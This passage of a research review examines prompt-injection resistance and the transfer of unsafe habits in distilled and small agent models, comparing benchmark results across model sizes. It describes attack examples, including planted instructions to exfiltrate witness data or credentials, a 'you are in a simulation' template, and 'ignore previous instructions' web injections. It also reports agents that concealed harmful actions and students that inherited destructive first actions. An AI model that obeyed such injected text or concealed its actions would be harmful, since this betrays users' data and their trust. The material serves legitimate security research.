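| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.29 → 57.14 | 3.17 → 12.70 | 58.33 → 86.02 | 6.02 → 3.10 |
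| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 30.09 → 41.96 | 40.05 → 37.01 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | not tested | not tested | 50.23 → 77.82 | 19.86 → 3.15 |

After training, every model completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer harmful code tasks. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often. Qwen refused more often but also completed four times as many harmful tasks. The share of its attempts that ended in neither a refusal nor a success fell from 83% to 30%, so much of the increase in completed tasks came from the model failing less often. The web percentages are consistent with a test of 63 tasks, in which case Qwen's refusals rose from two to eight.

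Llama's loss of refusals looks like a case of the shallow refusal described earlier. Before training, all of its refusals of web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it gave high probability to opening words that started on the task. Hahm and colleagues then forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", which restored its refusals but little of its judgement about when to refuse. The model refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

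Safety training can survive further training better than it did in Hahm's models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were trained for safety and then for helpfulness. 84% of the safety gains persisted, although the second round was expected to undo them. These agents had learned safety while acting as agents, whereas Hahm's models came with their developers' general safety training. That might explain the different results, but the studies also used different training data and measured different failures.

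Neither study tested agents with instructions planted in tool results. Hahm's figures support the claim that agent training can weaken refusal, but they provide little evidence about injections that ask for something harmless.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a habit that is not visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

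Subliminal transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, suggest this may be because distillation moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviour that never appears in the training text.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, and with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, which started at a rate of 8.9%, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

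Other experiments suggest that a teacher's tendencies can spread through more ordinary data. *Imprinting* (2026) distilled students on correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. The student whose teacher accepted a risk of human harm also accepted it, while the student whose teacher was more cautious chose the safer option. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Llama-2 students picked up a teacher's weakened safety only once the weakening passed a sharp threshold, whereas transfer to Qwen2.5 students grew continuously.

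### Unsafe habits in filtered trajectories

Dang and colleagues tested whether an unsafe habit could pass between agents in the same way. They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks whose correct solution was to delete something, such as a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "purge".

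The student trained on the remaining plans and then attempted 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity. Its tools allowed both destructive actions and reversible ones, such as suspending the account. The main measure was how often the student's first substantive action was destructive.

Two of the team's four settings replaced deletion with a habit involving `chmod`, a command that changes who may read, write or run a file. The figures below are for a Llama 3.1 8B teacher and student, and the baseline is the same model without fine-tuning.

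| Setting | Habit | Were actions executed? | Baseline (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tools | Destructive action first | No | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Shell commands | `chmod` before equivalent commands | No | 5 | 30 |
| Multi-turn environment | Destructive action first | Yes | 3.2 | 24.9 |
| TerminalBench | `chmod` with full permissions for everyone | Yes | 0.0 | 7.7 |

In the two settings without execution, the agent wrote a plan in a single turn and received no tool results. The structured-tool training examples were also single-turn plans, so they can't show whether clean trajectories teach a student model to obey tool results.

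The multi-turn environment ran each tool call and returned its result, for up to eight turns. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the baseline. The TerminalBench result is much weaker because it rests on two of 26 tasks in a single run, and Dang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish it from noise.

#### Controls

Fine-tuning on any short plans might make an agent act hastily, whatever its teacher's habits, so the team trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

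In the structured-tool setting, the controls chose a destructive action first in 16.4% and 6.9% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the baseline, probably because all the students had learned to commit to one action immediately. When the multi-turn environment let them investigate first, the controls' rates fell to 5.1% and 4.9%, close to the baseline's 3.2%, while the biased student's stayed at 24.9%. The 20-point gap between the biased student and the format-matched control is the best evidence in the study that the teacher's habit itself passed to the student.

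#### Large to small

The original April 2026 version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported in its abstract that the student's deletion rate was 100%, against 5% for the baseline, and that transfer was strongest from large models to small ones. A revised version replaced the 20 test tasks with 100 and repeated the training three times for each pair.

| Teacher → student | Increase (points) | Baseline (%) | Student average (%) | Lowest and highest run (%) |
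|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → Llama 8B | 34.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 8.8 to 59.8 |
| Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 14.8 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 5.2 to 22.6 |
| Llama 8B → Llama 3B | 13.0 | 3.6 | 16.6 | 0.0 to 28.0 |
| Llama 8B → Qwen 7B | 9.3 | 16.2 | 25.5 | 3.6 to 37.4 |
| Llama 3B → Llama 3B | 7.1 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 to 16.0 |

The increase was 13.0 points from a large model to a small one and 14.8 from small to large, so Dang and colleagues withdrew the claim of an asymmetry. The shell-command results still show an asymmetry, with an increase of 45 points from 8B to 3B and none from 3B to 8B, but they come from the earlier 20-task test, which the team now treats as evidence that an effect exists but not of its size. The habit also passed between models of the same size, with increases of 29.3 points at 14B and 16.2 at 32B.

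The Llama pairs are also more closely related than their sizes suggest, because Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one. Only the Qwen pair crosses model families. Its average increase is modest, and one of its three runs ended far below the baseline.

#### How the habit might pass

Dang and colleagues used a language model as a second filter. It removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. The plans therefore contained little that a reader would recognise as destructive. The biased teacher's visible actions were slightly less consequential than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

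The filter may have passed information to the student by changing which tasks it saw. It removed 39% to 84% of the 8B teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. However, transfer also occurred at 14B and 32B, where the filter kept most of the data. The team could not identify the cause.

The mechanism behind Dang and colleagues' result may differ from the one behind the cat experiment. They found their largest effect in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning, and they found some transfer from Llama to Qwen, which do not share a base model. They trained all their student models with LoRA, so it is unknown whether the habit would also transfer with full fine-tuning. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning did not occur with full fine-tuning.

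Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar failure of filtering in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 trajectories, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program's work. After fine-tuning on them, the Llama model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of trials of a test scenario, up from 4.6%. Removing the harmful steps before training lowered the rate only to 24.6%. Training on trajectories that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5% when Gemini wrote them and 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Dixit used a single prompt for this scenario, so the exact rates may not generalise, but their order suggests that both the agent training and the source of the trajectories contributed to the leaks.

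#### Habits that depend on a trigger

The experiments with filtered trajectories mostly concern general tendencies, and behaviours that depend on a trigger seem to transfer less easily. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to be destructive only when a particular phrase appeared. Its students inherited nothing measurable, but the teacher itself had learned the rule only weakly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time they saw a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits could inherit substantially more.

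Resistance to injections is also conditional, because it appears only when a tool result contains an unauthorised instruction. A teacher may have learned to ignore such instructions reliably, but its clean trajectories contain no examples of this. If resistance behaves like these artificial triggers, a student trained only on the text of those trajectories is unlikely to inherit it.

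## Resisting an injection and failing to carry it out

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a model resists injections or that it is too weak to carry them out. If a small model obeys an email asking for the user's bank statement but mistypes the attacker's address, the attack fails, and a benchmark records the same result as if the model had ignored the instruction. The difference matters for distilled agents because training on a teacher's tool use makes a student better at carrying out instructions in general, including injected ones.

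### Three steps to a successful attack

For an injection to succeed, the model has to understand the instruction ($U$), adopt it as something to do ($A$) and execute it correctly ($E$). The ASR is the product of three probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(U)\times P(A\mid U)\times P(E\mid U,A)$$

Here $P(A\mid U)$ is the share of understood instructions that the model adopts, and $P(E\mid U,A)$ is the share of adopted instructions that it completes. Training against injections aims to lower adoption. Understanding and execution depend mostly on the model's general ability and the attack's difficulty.

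The following figures are invented to illustrate the point.

| | Understands | Adopts | Executes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Large model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Small model after distillation for tool use | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |

Out of 1,000 attacks, the small model understands 900, adopts 450 and completes 90. The large model understands all 1,000, adopts 100 and completes 95. Their attack success rates are almost equal, but the small model is five times as likely to adopt an instruction it has understood.

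If distillation for tool use then raises the small model's execution rate from 0.2 to 0.8, its ASR rises from 9% to 36% with no change in its safety training. The model had little resistance to begin with, and its ASR was low because it often failed to carry out the injected instructions, a weakness that distillation was supposed to remove. A developer who compared only the two ASRs might wrongly conclude that distillation had damaged the model's resistance.

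Poor execution is also unreliable protection. An agent that sends the attacker the wrong document has failed at the attacker's task but may still have leaked something private.

### Models too weak to hijack

The idea that a model can be too weak to hijack dates from early research on injections. In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe experiments they ran in 2022 on now-obsolete models. They set up simple applications, such as a grammar corrector, and added an instruction to the text the application was supposed to process. One instruction was to print "I hate humans". They counted an attack as successful if the output was similar enough to the text the attacker wanted.

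Sandoval and colleagues argue that a model has to be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before an attacker can hijack it. GPT-2 wrote answers related to the injected text but didn't do what the text asked. Injections hijacked GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in 7.85% of cases, and GPT-3 Davinci, which has 175 billion, in 24.28%. The rates were 8.57% for Google's T5 and 45.71% for Meta's OPT.

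Their broader claim that larger models are more vulnerable has less support. They write that Davinci appears four times as vulnerable as GPT-3 Ada, which they list at 350 million parameters, but their results show a higher rate for Ada (26%) than for Davinci. The rate was 31% for Babbage, which is larger than Ada, and 18% for Curie, which is larger still. Ada was also far more vulnerable than GPT-2 despite being smaller, probably because OpenAI had trained this version of Ada to follow instructions.

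An attacker can also make an instruction too obscure for a model to understand. When Yu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, direct injections succeeded 85.1% of the time. The rate fell to 62.1% for leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and to 45.2% for Base64, which makes text look like random characters. The model probably failed to decode many of these instructions. A more capable model that was equally likely to follow the instructions it understood might decode them and so be easier to attack.

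### Models too weak to finish the attack

Some models adopt the attacker's instruction but make mistakes carrying it out. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 629 pairs of user and attacker tasks. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest this is because less capable models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked.

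One of the paper's attacks told an agent running on GPT-4o to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack success rate was 0% because the agent often did only one of the two. If the agent booked the hotel but didn't send the email, the attack would count as a failure even though the user would be left with an expensive booking.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not test any small models as defined here. Their two open models, Llama 3 70B and Command R+, are both much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in their results, with the highest utility of the ten models and a better trade-off between utility and security than GPT-4o.

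More recent models can be highly capable without being highly vulnerable. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 89.5% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, and that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time without any added defence. A model that completes so many of the user's tasks could probably have completed most of the attacker's too, so its ASR is likely low because it rarely adopted the injected instructions. Capable models also differ widely in vulnerability. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on tool use succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

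Execution can also vary within a single model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical equipment and found that they never refused or asked for confirmation. The overall ASR of GPT-6 Astra rose from 72.22% at low reasoning effort to 94.29% at high effort. The model refused nothing at either setting, so the rise plausibly came from better execution. This is weaker evidence about injections, because the overall ASR also covers harmful requests from users. For injections alone, the ASR ranged only from 81.82% to 90.91% across all models and settings, which would fit nine and ten successes out of 11.

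### Comparing models that can do the user's task

One way to reduce the effect of incompetence is to compare only models that reliably do the user's task. Yu and colleagues measured benign accuracy, the share of tasks a model completed on clean prompts, for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They then replaced the harmless data in the prompts with injected text. The full set of 480 synthetic prompts combined 40 payloads, six templates and two kinds of harmless data.

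| Model | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (4-bit) | 100 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 27.1 |

The 0.5B model has the lowest ASR of the Qwen models, but it also failed a quarter of the harmless tasks. If inability also made it fail a quarter of the attacker's tasks, its ASR on the tasks it could do would be about 43%, higher than the 3B model's. This correction is crude because the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty, but it shows how incompetence could make the smallest model look safest.

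Among the Qwen models with at least 90% benign accuracy, the ASR rose to 47.0% at 7B and then fell to 42.5% at 14B. The fall may mean little, because a difference of 4.5 points could easily arise by chance with this number of prompts, and because the team had quantised the 14B model, storing its parameters at lower precision to fit it on one graphics card.

Comparing model families is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are nearly the same size and both had perfect benign accuracy, but their attack success rates differed by about 20 points, twice the range among the Qwen models that passed the 90% threshold. Yu and colleagues suggest that training and chat format could explain the difference, and conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability.

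### Injections on real web pages

Most studies use injections that researchers wrote. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, instead looked for injections that other people had put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the code.

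Many of these injections came from site owners who wanted to disrupt or identify AI systems that read their pages. The most common template was a command to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Other injections were meant to obtain a favourable review or to get a job candidate a perfect score.

The team then tested whether models would follow such instructions. It chose 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model saw every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs:

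- plain text, with all the HTML code removed;
- HTML, including tags, scripts and comments;
- the raw server response, including its headers;
- a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser renders it.

The researchers read every response to check whether the model followed the injection and whether it pointed the injection out. The last column below excludes runs that ended in an error.

| Models | Runs | Followed | Errors | Detected | Followed, errors excluded |
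|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8B) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 195 (16.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 5.0% |
| Medium (8B to 70B) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 284 (14.2%) | 414 (20.7%) | 0.7% |
| Large (70B or more) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 144 (12.0%) | 166 (13.8%) | 1.3% |
| Closed, size unknown | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 31 (3.9%) | 201 (25.1%) | 0.7% |

The small models followed injections several times as often as the other groups, and excluding errors widens the gap slightly. They probably adopted more of the instructions they read. Poor execution can't explain the gap, because it would have lowered their rate. Many of the injections asked only for a change in the written output, which a weak model can make, and no model had tools to do anything more.

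Errors matter more in the comparison between formats. Models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text, 1.1% in HTML, 1.1% in snapshots and 0.2% in raw responses. But 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, compared with 0.7% for plain text, because the pages were too long for some models' context windows. Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as resistance. Snapshots are a better comparison, because only 3.5% of those runs failed and models still followed injections much less often than in plain text. One likely reason is that snapshots preserve some of the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish the injected text from the main content.

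On plain text, the small models followed 8.0% of injections and the other groups 2.4% to 3.4%. That 8.0% accounts for 24 of the 50 injections the small models followed across all formats. The remaining 26 were in the other three formats, where the other ten models together followed only about four. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the overall gap mainly to plain text, which their figures don't seem to support. The small models did worse without the page's structure, but they also seem to have made less use of it when it was present.

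Detecting an injection did not guarantee resisting it either. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Conversely, the small models seldom mentioned an injection, but in about three-quarters of their runs they did not follow it, report it or fail with an error.

The small group contained only three models (Qwen3.5 0.8B, LFM-2 2.6B and Llama 3.1 8B), so one unusually weak model could account for much of the group's average. The medium group included a 9B and an 11B model, which count as small under this report's definition. The study also did not compare students with their teachers or starting checkpoints, so it can't show whether distillation contributed.

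The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only summarising, so it shows whether injected text changed what a model wrote but not whether an agent would go on to send an email or delete a file. Results on one can be a poor guide to the other, because the gap between them varies by model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web agents with up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection after each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks that aimed to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, while attacks that aimed to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. For Kimi K2, the two rates were 97.00% and 91.41%.

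The real web injections were also static text that nobody had adapted to the tested models. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5, and the revised ones on 30.66%. The low success rates on real pages are therefore weak evidence of how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

### Measures for a fair comparison

An agent's utility, the share of users' tasks it completes, helps to show whether a low attack success rate (ASR) comes from resisting injections or from failing to carry them out. Before fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 8B agent that Mu and colleagues studied already had a low ASR, but it completed only 24.85% of users' tasks under attack, so it might simply have failed at most things. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR further and raised utility to 31.82%. The increase in utility is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap,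 but the agent doesn't seem to have become safer by becoming less able.

Researchers should also state how they score an agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues count a user's task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) points out that an agent can call the attacker's tool and then finish the user's task. If a study counts that as success for the user, high utility under attack does not show that the agent resisted the injection.

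Researchers can test which attacks a model can carry out by giving it the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests. If an agent can't forward a bank statement when its user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence of resistance. This test works best with harmless tasks, because a model may refuse a harmful one whoever asks. The fairest attack success rate (ASR) would cover only the tasks that every model in the comparison can complete, so that all of them face the same attacks.

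*Heads of Security* (2026) excludes tasks that can exceed the context limit when run on the undefended model, which avoids counting an overlong input as a successful defence.

Studies should report attempted attacks as well as completed ones. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, measures both, and *Meta-SecAlign* defines the two rates. The intermediate ASR counts every run in which the attack diverts the agent at any point, and the end-to-end ASR counts only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. In the invented example above, the small model would have an intermediate ASR of 45% and the large model 10%, although their end-to-end rates are almost the same. A single figure can hide this difference. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for instance, cites WASP success rates of 16% to 86% without specifying whether the agents finished the attacks or only started them.

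Attempts are harder to score than completions. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two judges to score 14,560 agent runs. The judges reported similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. A study that reports attempts therefore needs to define what counts as one, such as any call to the tool the attacker named.

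Failed attacks also need a strict definition. When Yu and colleagues compared hijacked and resisted runs on AgentDojo, they counted a run as resisted only if the agent ignored the injection and completed the user's task. Under this rule, a run in which the agent completes neither the injected task nor the user's task does not count as resisted.

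## Injection resistance measured across model sizes

If being small makes a model easier to hijack, a developer's cheapest model should do worse than its flagship under the same attacks. Three large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 can be used to check this, but their results conflict. Most of the models tested are closed, so the results apply more to products sold as small models than to models known to be small.

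### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack agents running on 13 models. Over about three weeks, 464 participants made nearly 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Each scenario began partway through an agent's work, just before the agent read an email, file or web page that the participant could partly rewrite. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

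In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final response showed any sign of the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) covers all attempts, including the three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging.

| Model | Written reasoning | ASR (%) | Harmful actions it also concealed (%) | Implied rate of harmful actions (%) |
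|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.5 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 1.0 | 37.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 1.3 | 41.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 8.5 | About 53 | About 16 |

Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate (ASR) is lowest for Opus, the large tier, higher for Sonnet, the medium tier, and highest for Haiku, the small tier. These differences are small compared with the gap between developers. Attacks succeeded more than six times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's flagship, as against Haiku.

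The last column estimates how often each model took the harmful action by dividing its ASR by the share of harmful actions it concealed. The result is not exact because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks. Opus's ASR is well under half of Haiku's, but its estimated rate of harmful actions is about two-thirds of Haiku's. Part of the difference in ASR between the tiers therefore comes from what the models told the user afterwards. The estimated rate of harmful actions is more relevant to a user whose money has already left the account.

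Haiku wrote out its reasoning before acting, while the larger models, Sonnet and Opus, ran with reasoning turned off. If reasoning helps a model resist injections, this gave Haiku an advantage, and the table understates the effect of tier within the Claude family.

Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, not statistically significant) between attack success rate and capability, measured by GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a small-tier model, was more resistant than the older, higher-tier Nova 1 Premier. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its resistance than its capability does.

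The exact percentages depend on who was attacking. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and anyone could switch models. However, most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160), and attacks did not consistently succeed more often on the models that more people attacked. The team also ran each attack only once per model. Participants had far more information than a real attacker usually has, so the rates are not estimates of how often injections succeed in practice.

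None of the 13 models is known to have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the open models were all much larger. The competition therefore provides no evidence about models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Attacks that carry over from strong models to weak ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether an attack that had worked on one model would work on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on all 13 models and two more. They didn't run attacks that needed image support on models without it.

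| Model the attacks had already broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% on repetition | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong training requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model. One especially versatile template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. Near-identical versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

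The difficulty of the scenarios could explain part of this pattern. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so all 44 successful attacks on it come from those 13, which may be the easiest for an attacker. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios, probably including many in which nobody broke Opus. Comparing transfer within each scenario would separate the strength of an attack from the ease of the scenario.

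The measured safety gap between a student and its teacher depends on which model the attacks had already broken. With attacks that had broken Qwen, Opus looks invulnerable and Qwen looks very weak. With attacks that had broken Opus, Opus failed at least half the time and the other models failed 44% to 81% of the time, so much of the difference disappears. Developing attacks on the student and then trying them on the teacher therefore tends to exaggerate the gap, while developing them on the teacher first tends to understate it.

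An attacker who can break a strong teacher can probably also break a weaker student. This inference comes from unrelated models, because the competition included no known teacher-student pair. A pair that shared training text might share more weaknesses than the models in the table do.

### Single replies in the b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues built their benchmark, b3, from threat snapshots. Each snapshot records everything in an agent's context just before one call to its backbone model. In one, a legal assistant has retrieved a public court filing in which an attacker has planted an instruction to email protected witness information to an outside address. The researchers insert the attack, call the model once and score its output. They don't have to run the rest of the agent, so every model receives the attack in the same context.

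The benchmark has ten such agents, each with three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger one, and the basic prompt with a second call in which the same model judges the output. To collect attacks, the team turned the snapshots into a game in which 947 people wrote 194,331 different attacks against seven models. The team then tested 34 models on 210 of these attacks, the seven that worked best on average for each agent and level.

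A model's vulnerability score is the average

$$V(m)=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a\in A_i}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}s_k(a,i)$$

where $i$ is one of the 30 combinations of agent and level, $A_i$ is the set of 21 attacks for that agent, and $s_k(a,i)$ is the score of the $k$th of five repetitions. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. A vulnerability score of 0.30 is therefore not an ASR of 30%, because a model can earn it through many partial successes.

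Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the most secure of the 34 models, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and then Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Haiku's good result in the competition is therefore unlikely to come only from its reasoning setting. External filters are also unlikely to be the only cause. Bazinska and colleagues warn that closed models may include such filters, but Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch them off for the competition.

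Bazinska and colleagues conclude that size has no meaningful effect on security. Without reasoning, the larger models in a family had no significant advantage and were sometimes worse. With reasoning, larger models did modestly better. The scores with reasoning are these, with lower meaning more secure:

| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.31 (mini) | 0.38 (nano) |
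| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 (Pro) | 0.50 (Flash) | 0.53 (Flash-Lite) |
| Claude 4 | 0.31 (Opus) | 0.25 (Sonnet) | – |
| gpt-oss | 0.44 (120B) | – | 0.45 (20B) |

In the first two rows, each step down in size made the model more vulnerable, so "no meaningful effect" is too strong for them. The description fits gpt-oss, whose two sizes scored almost the same. Among the Claude 4 models, smaller ones were less vulnerable. Differences between developers are as large as those between sizes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as vulnerable as GPT-5-Nano.

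The ranking of models depends partly on the attacks used. When the team had a language model rewrite the attacks for ten new scenarios, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. When the team had the rewritten attacks adapted back to the original scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The rankings agree reasonably well, but a model's exact position means little.

Another limitation is that four of the ten agents face direct attacks typed by the user, such as a request to reveal the system prompt, rather than indirect injections. The ranking was roughly the same for both kinds of attack, however. The benchmark also doesn't measure utility, so a model could score well because it couldn't do what the attacker asked.

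### Reasoning in very small models

Written reasoning made most models in the b3 benchmark more secure. The only two it made less secure were GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each the smallest in its family. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only above a certain model size.

GPT-5-Nano used an average of 3,656 reasoning tokens per request, compared with 2,528 for GPT-5, and Flash-Lite also reasoned at greater length than the larger Gemini models. Short reasoning therefore does not explain why these two models did not benefit from it.

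Reasoning could make a tiny model less secure by making it more competent. In one b3 snapshot, the attacker wants the agent to copy the user's whole chat history into a field of a tool call. A very small model that adopts this instruction may copy only part of the history, so the attack scores low. If the model first plans the call step by step, it may copy everything. In the earlier breakdown's terms, reasoning would then improve execution without changing how often the model adopts an instruction. Larger models can already execute the attack, so reasoning could only help them recognise it. Researchers could test this by giving the tiny models the same copying task as a legitimate request, with and without reasoning.

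When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks collected in the competition, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% against Kimi K2 Thinking. Reasoning may help more than this difference suggests, because 211 of the 2,449 attacks were included because they had already worked on Kimi K2 Thinking. However, Moonshot AI released the two as separate models, so their training differs as well. Both are also very large, so the result isn't evidence about models small enough to run on a phone.

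Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier public competition led to a different conclusion about reasoning. For small models, the evidence that reasoning is harmful comes only from two closed products in one benchmark.

### Long tasks in INFUSE

The agents in *INFUSE* work for much longer. Each carries out one of 40 software tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, by issuing one command at a time in an isolated container. The researchers planted 56 attacks in places the agent might look, including files, settings and the output of commands. In one run, GPT-4o-mini had to remove insecure cryptography from a project. A fake audit notice in the output of its first command told it to verify the cloud credentials before changing anything. The model read the credentials, copied them into a project file and returned to its task.

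The benchmark measures attack success in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, even if the agent never finished the attack. In the second, a program looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file. The table gives both measures, along with the share of user tasks that GPT-4o-mini judged complete.

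| Model | Influenced by the injection (%) | Traces found (%) | User tasks completed, no attack (%) | User tasks completed, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6 | 15.3 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
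| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 46.1 |

GPT-5-Nano followed injections about a third as often as GPT-5, and Flash-Lite followed them less often than Flash. But not all small-tier models were resistant. GPT-4o-mini had one of the highest rates in the benchmark, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 41.9%.

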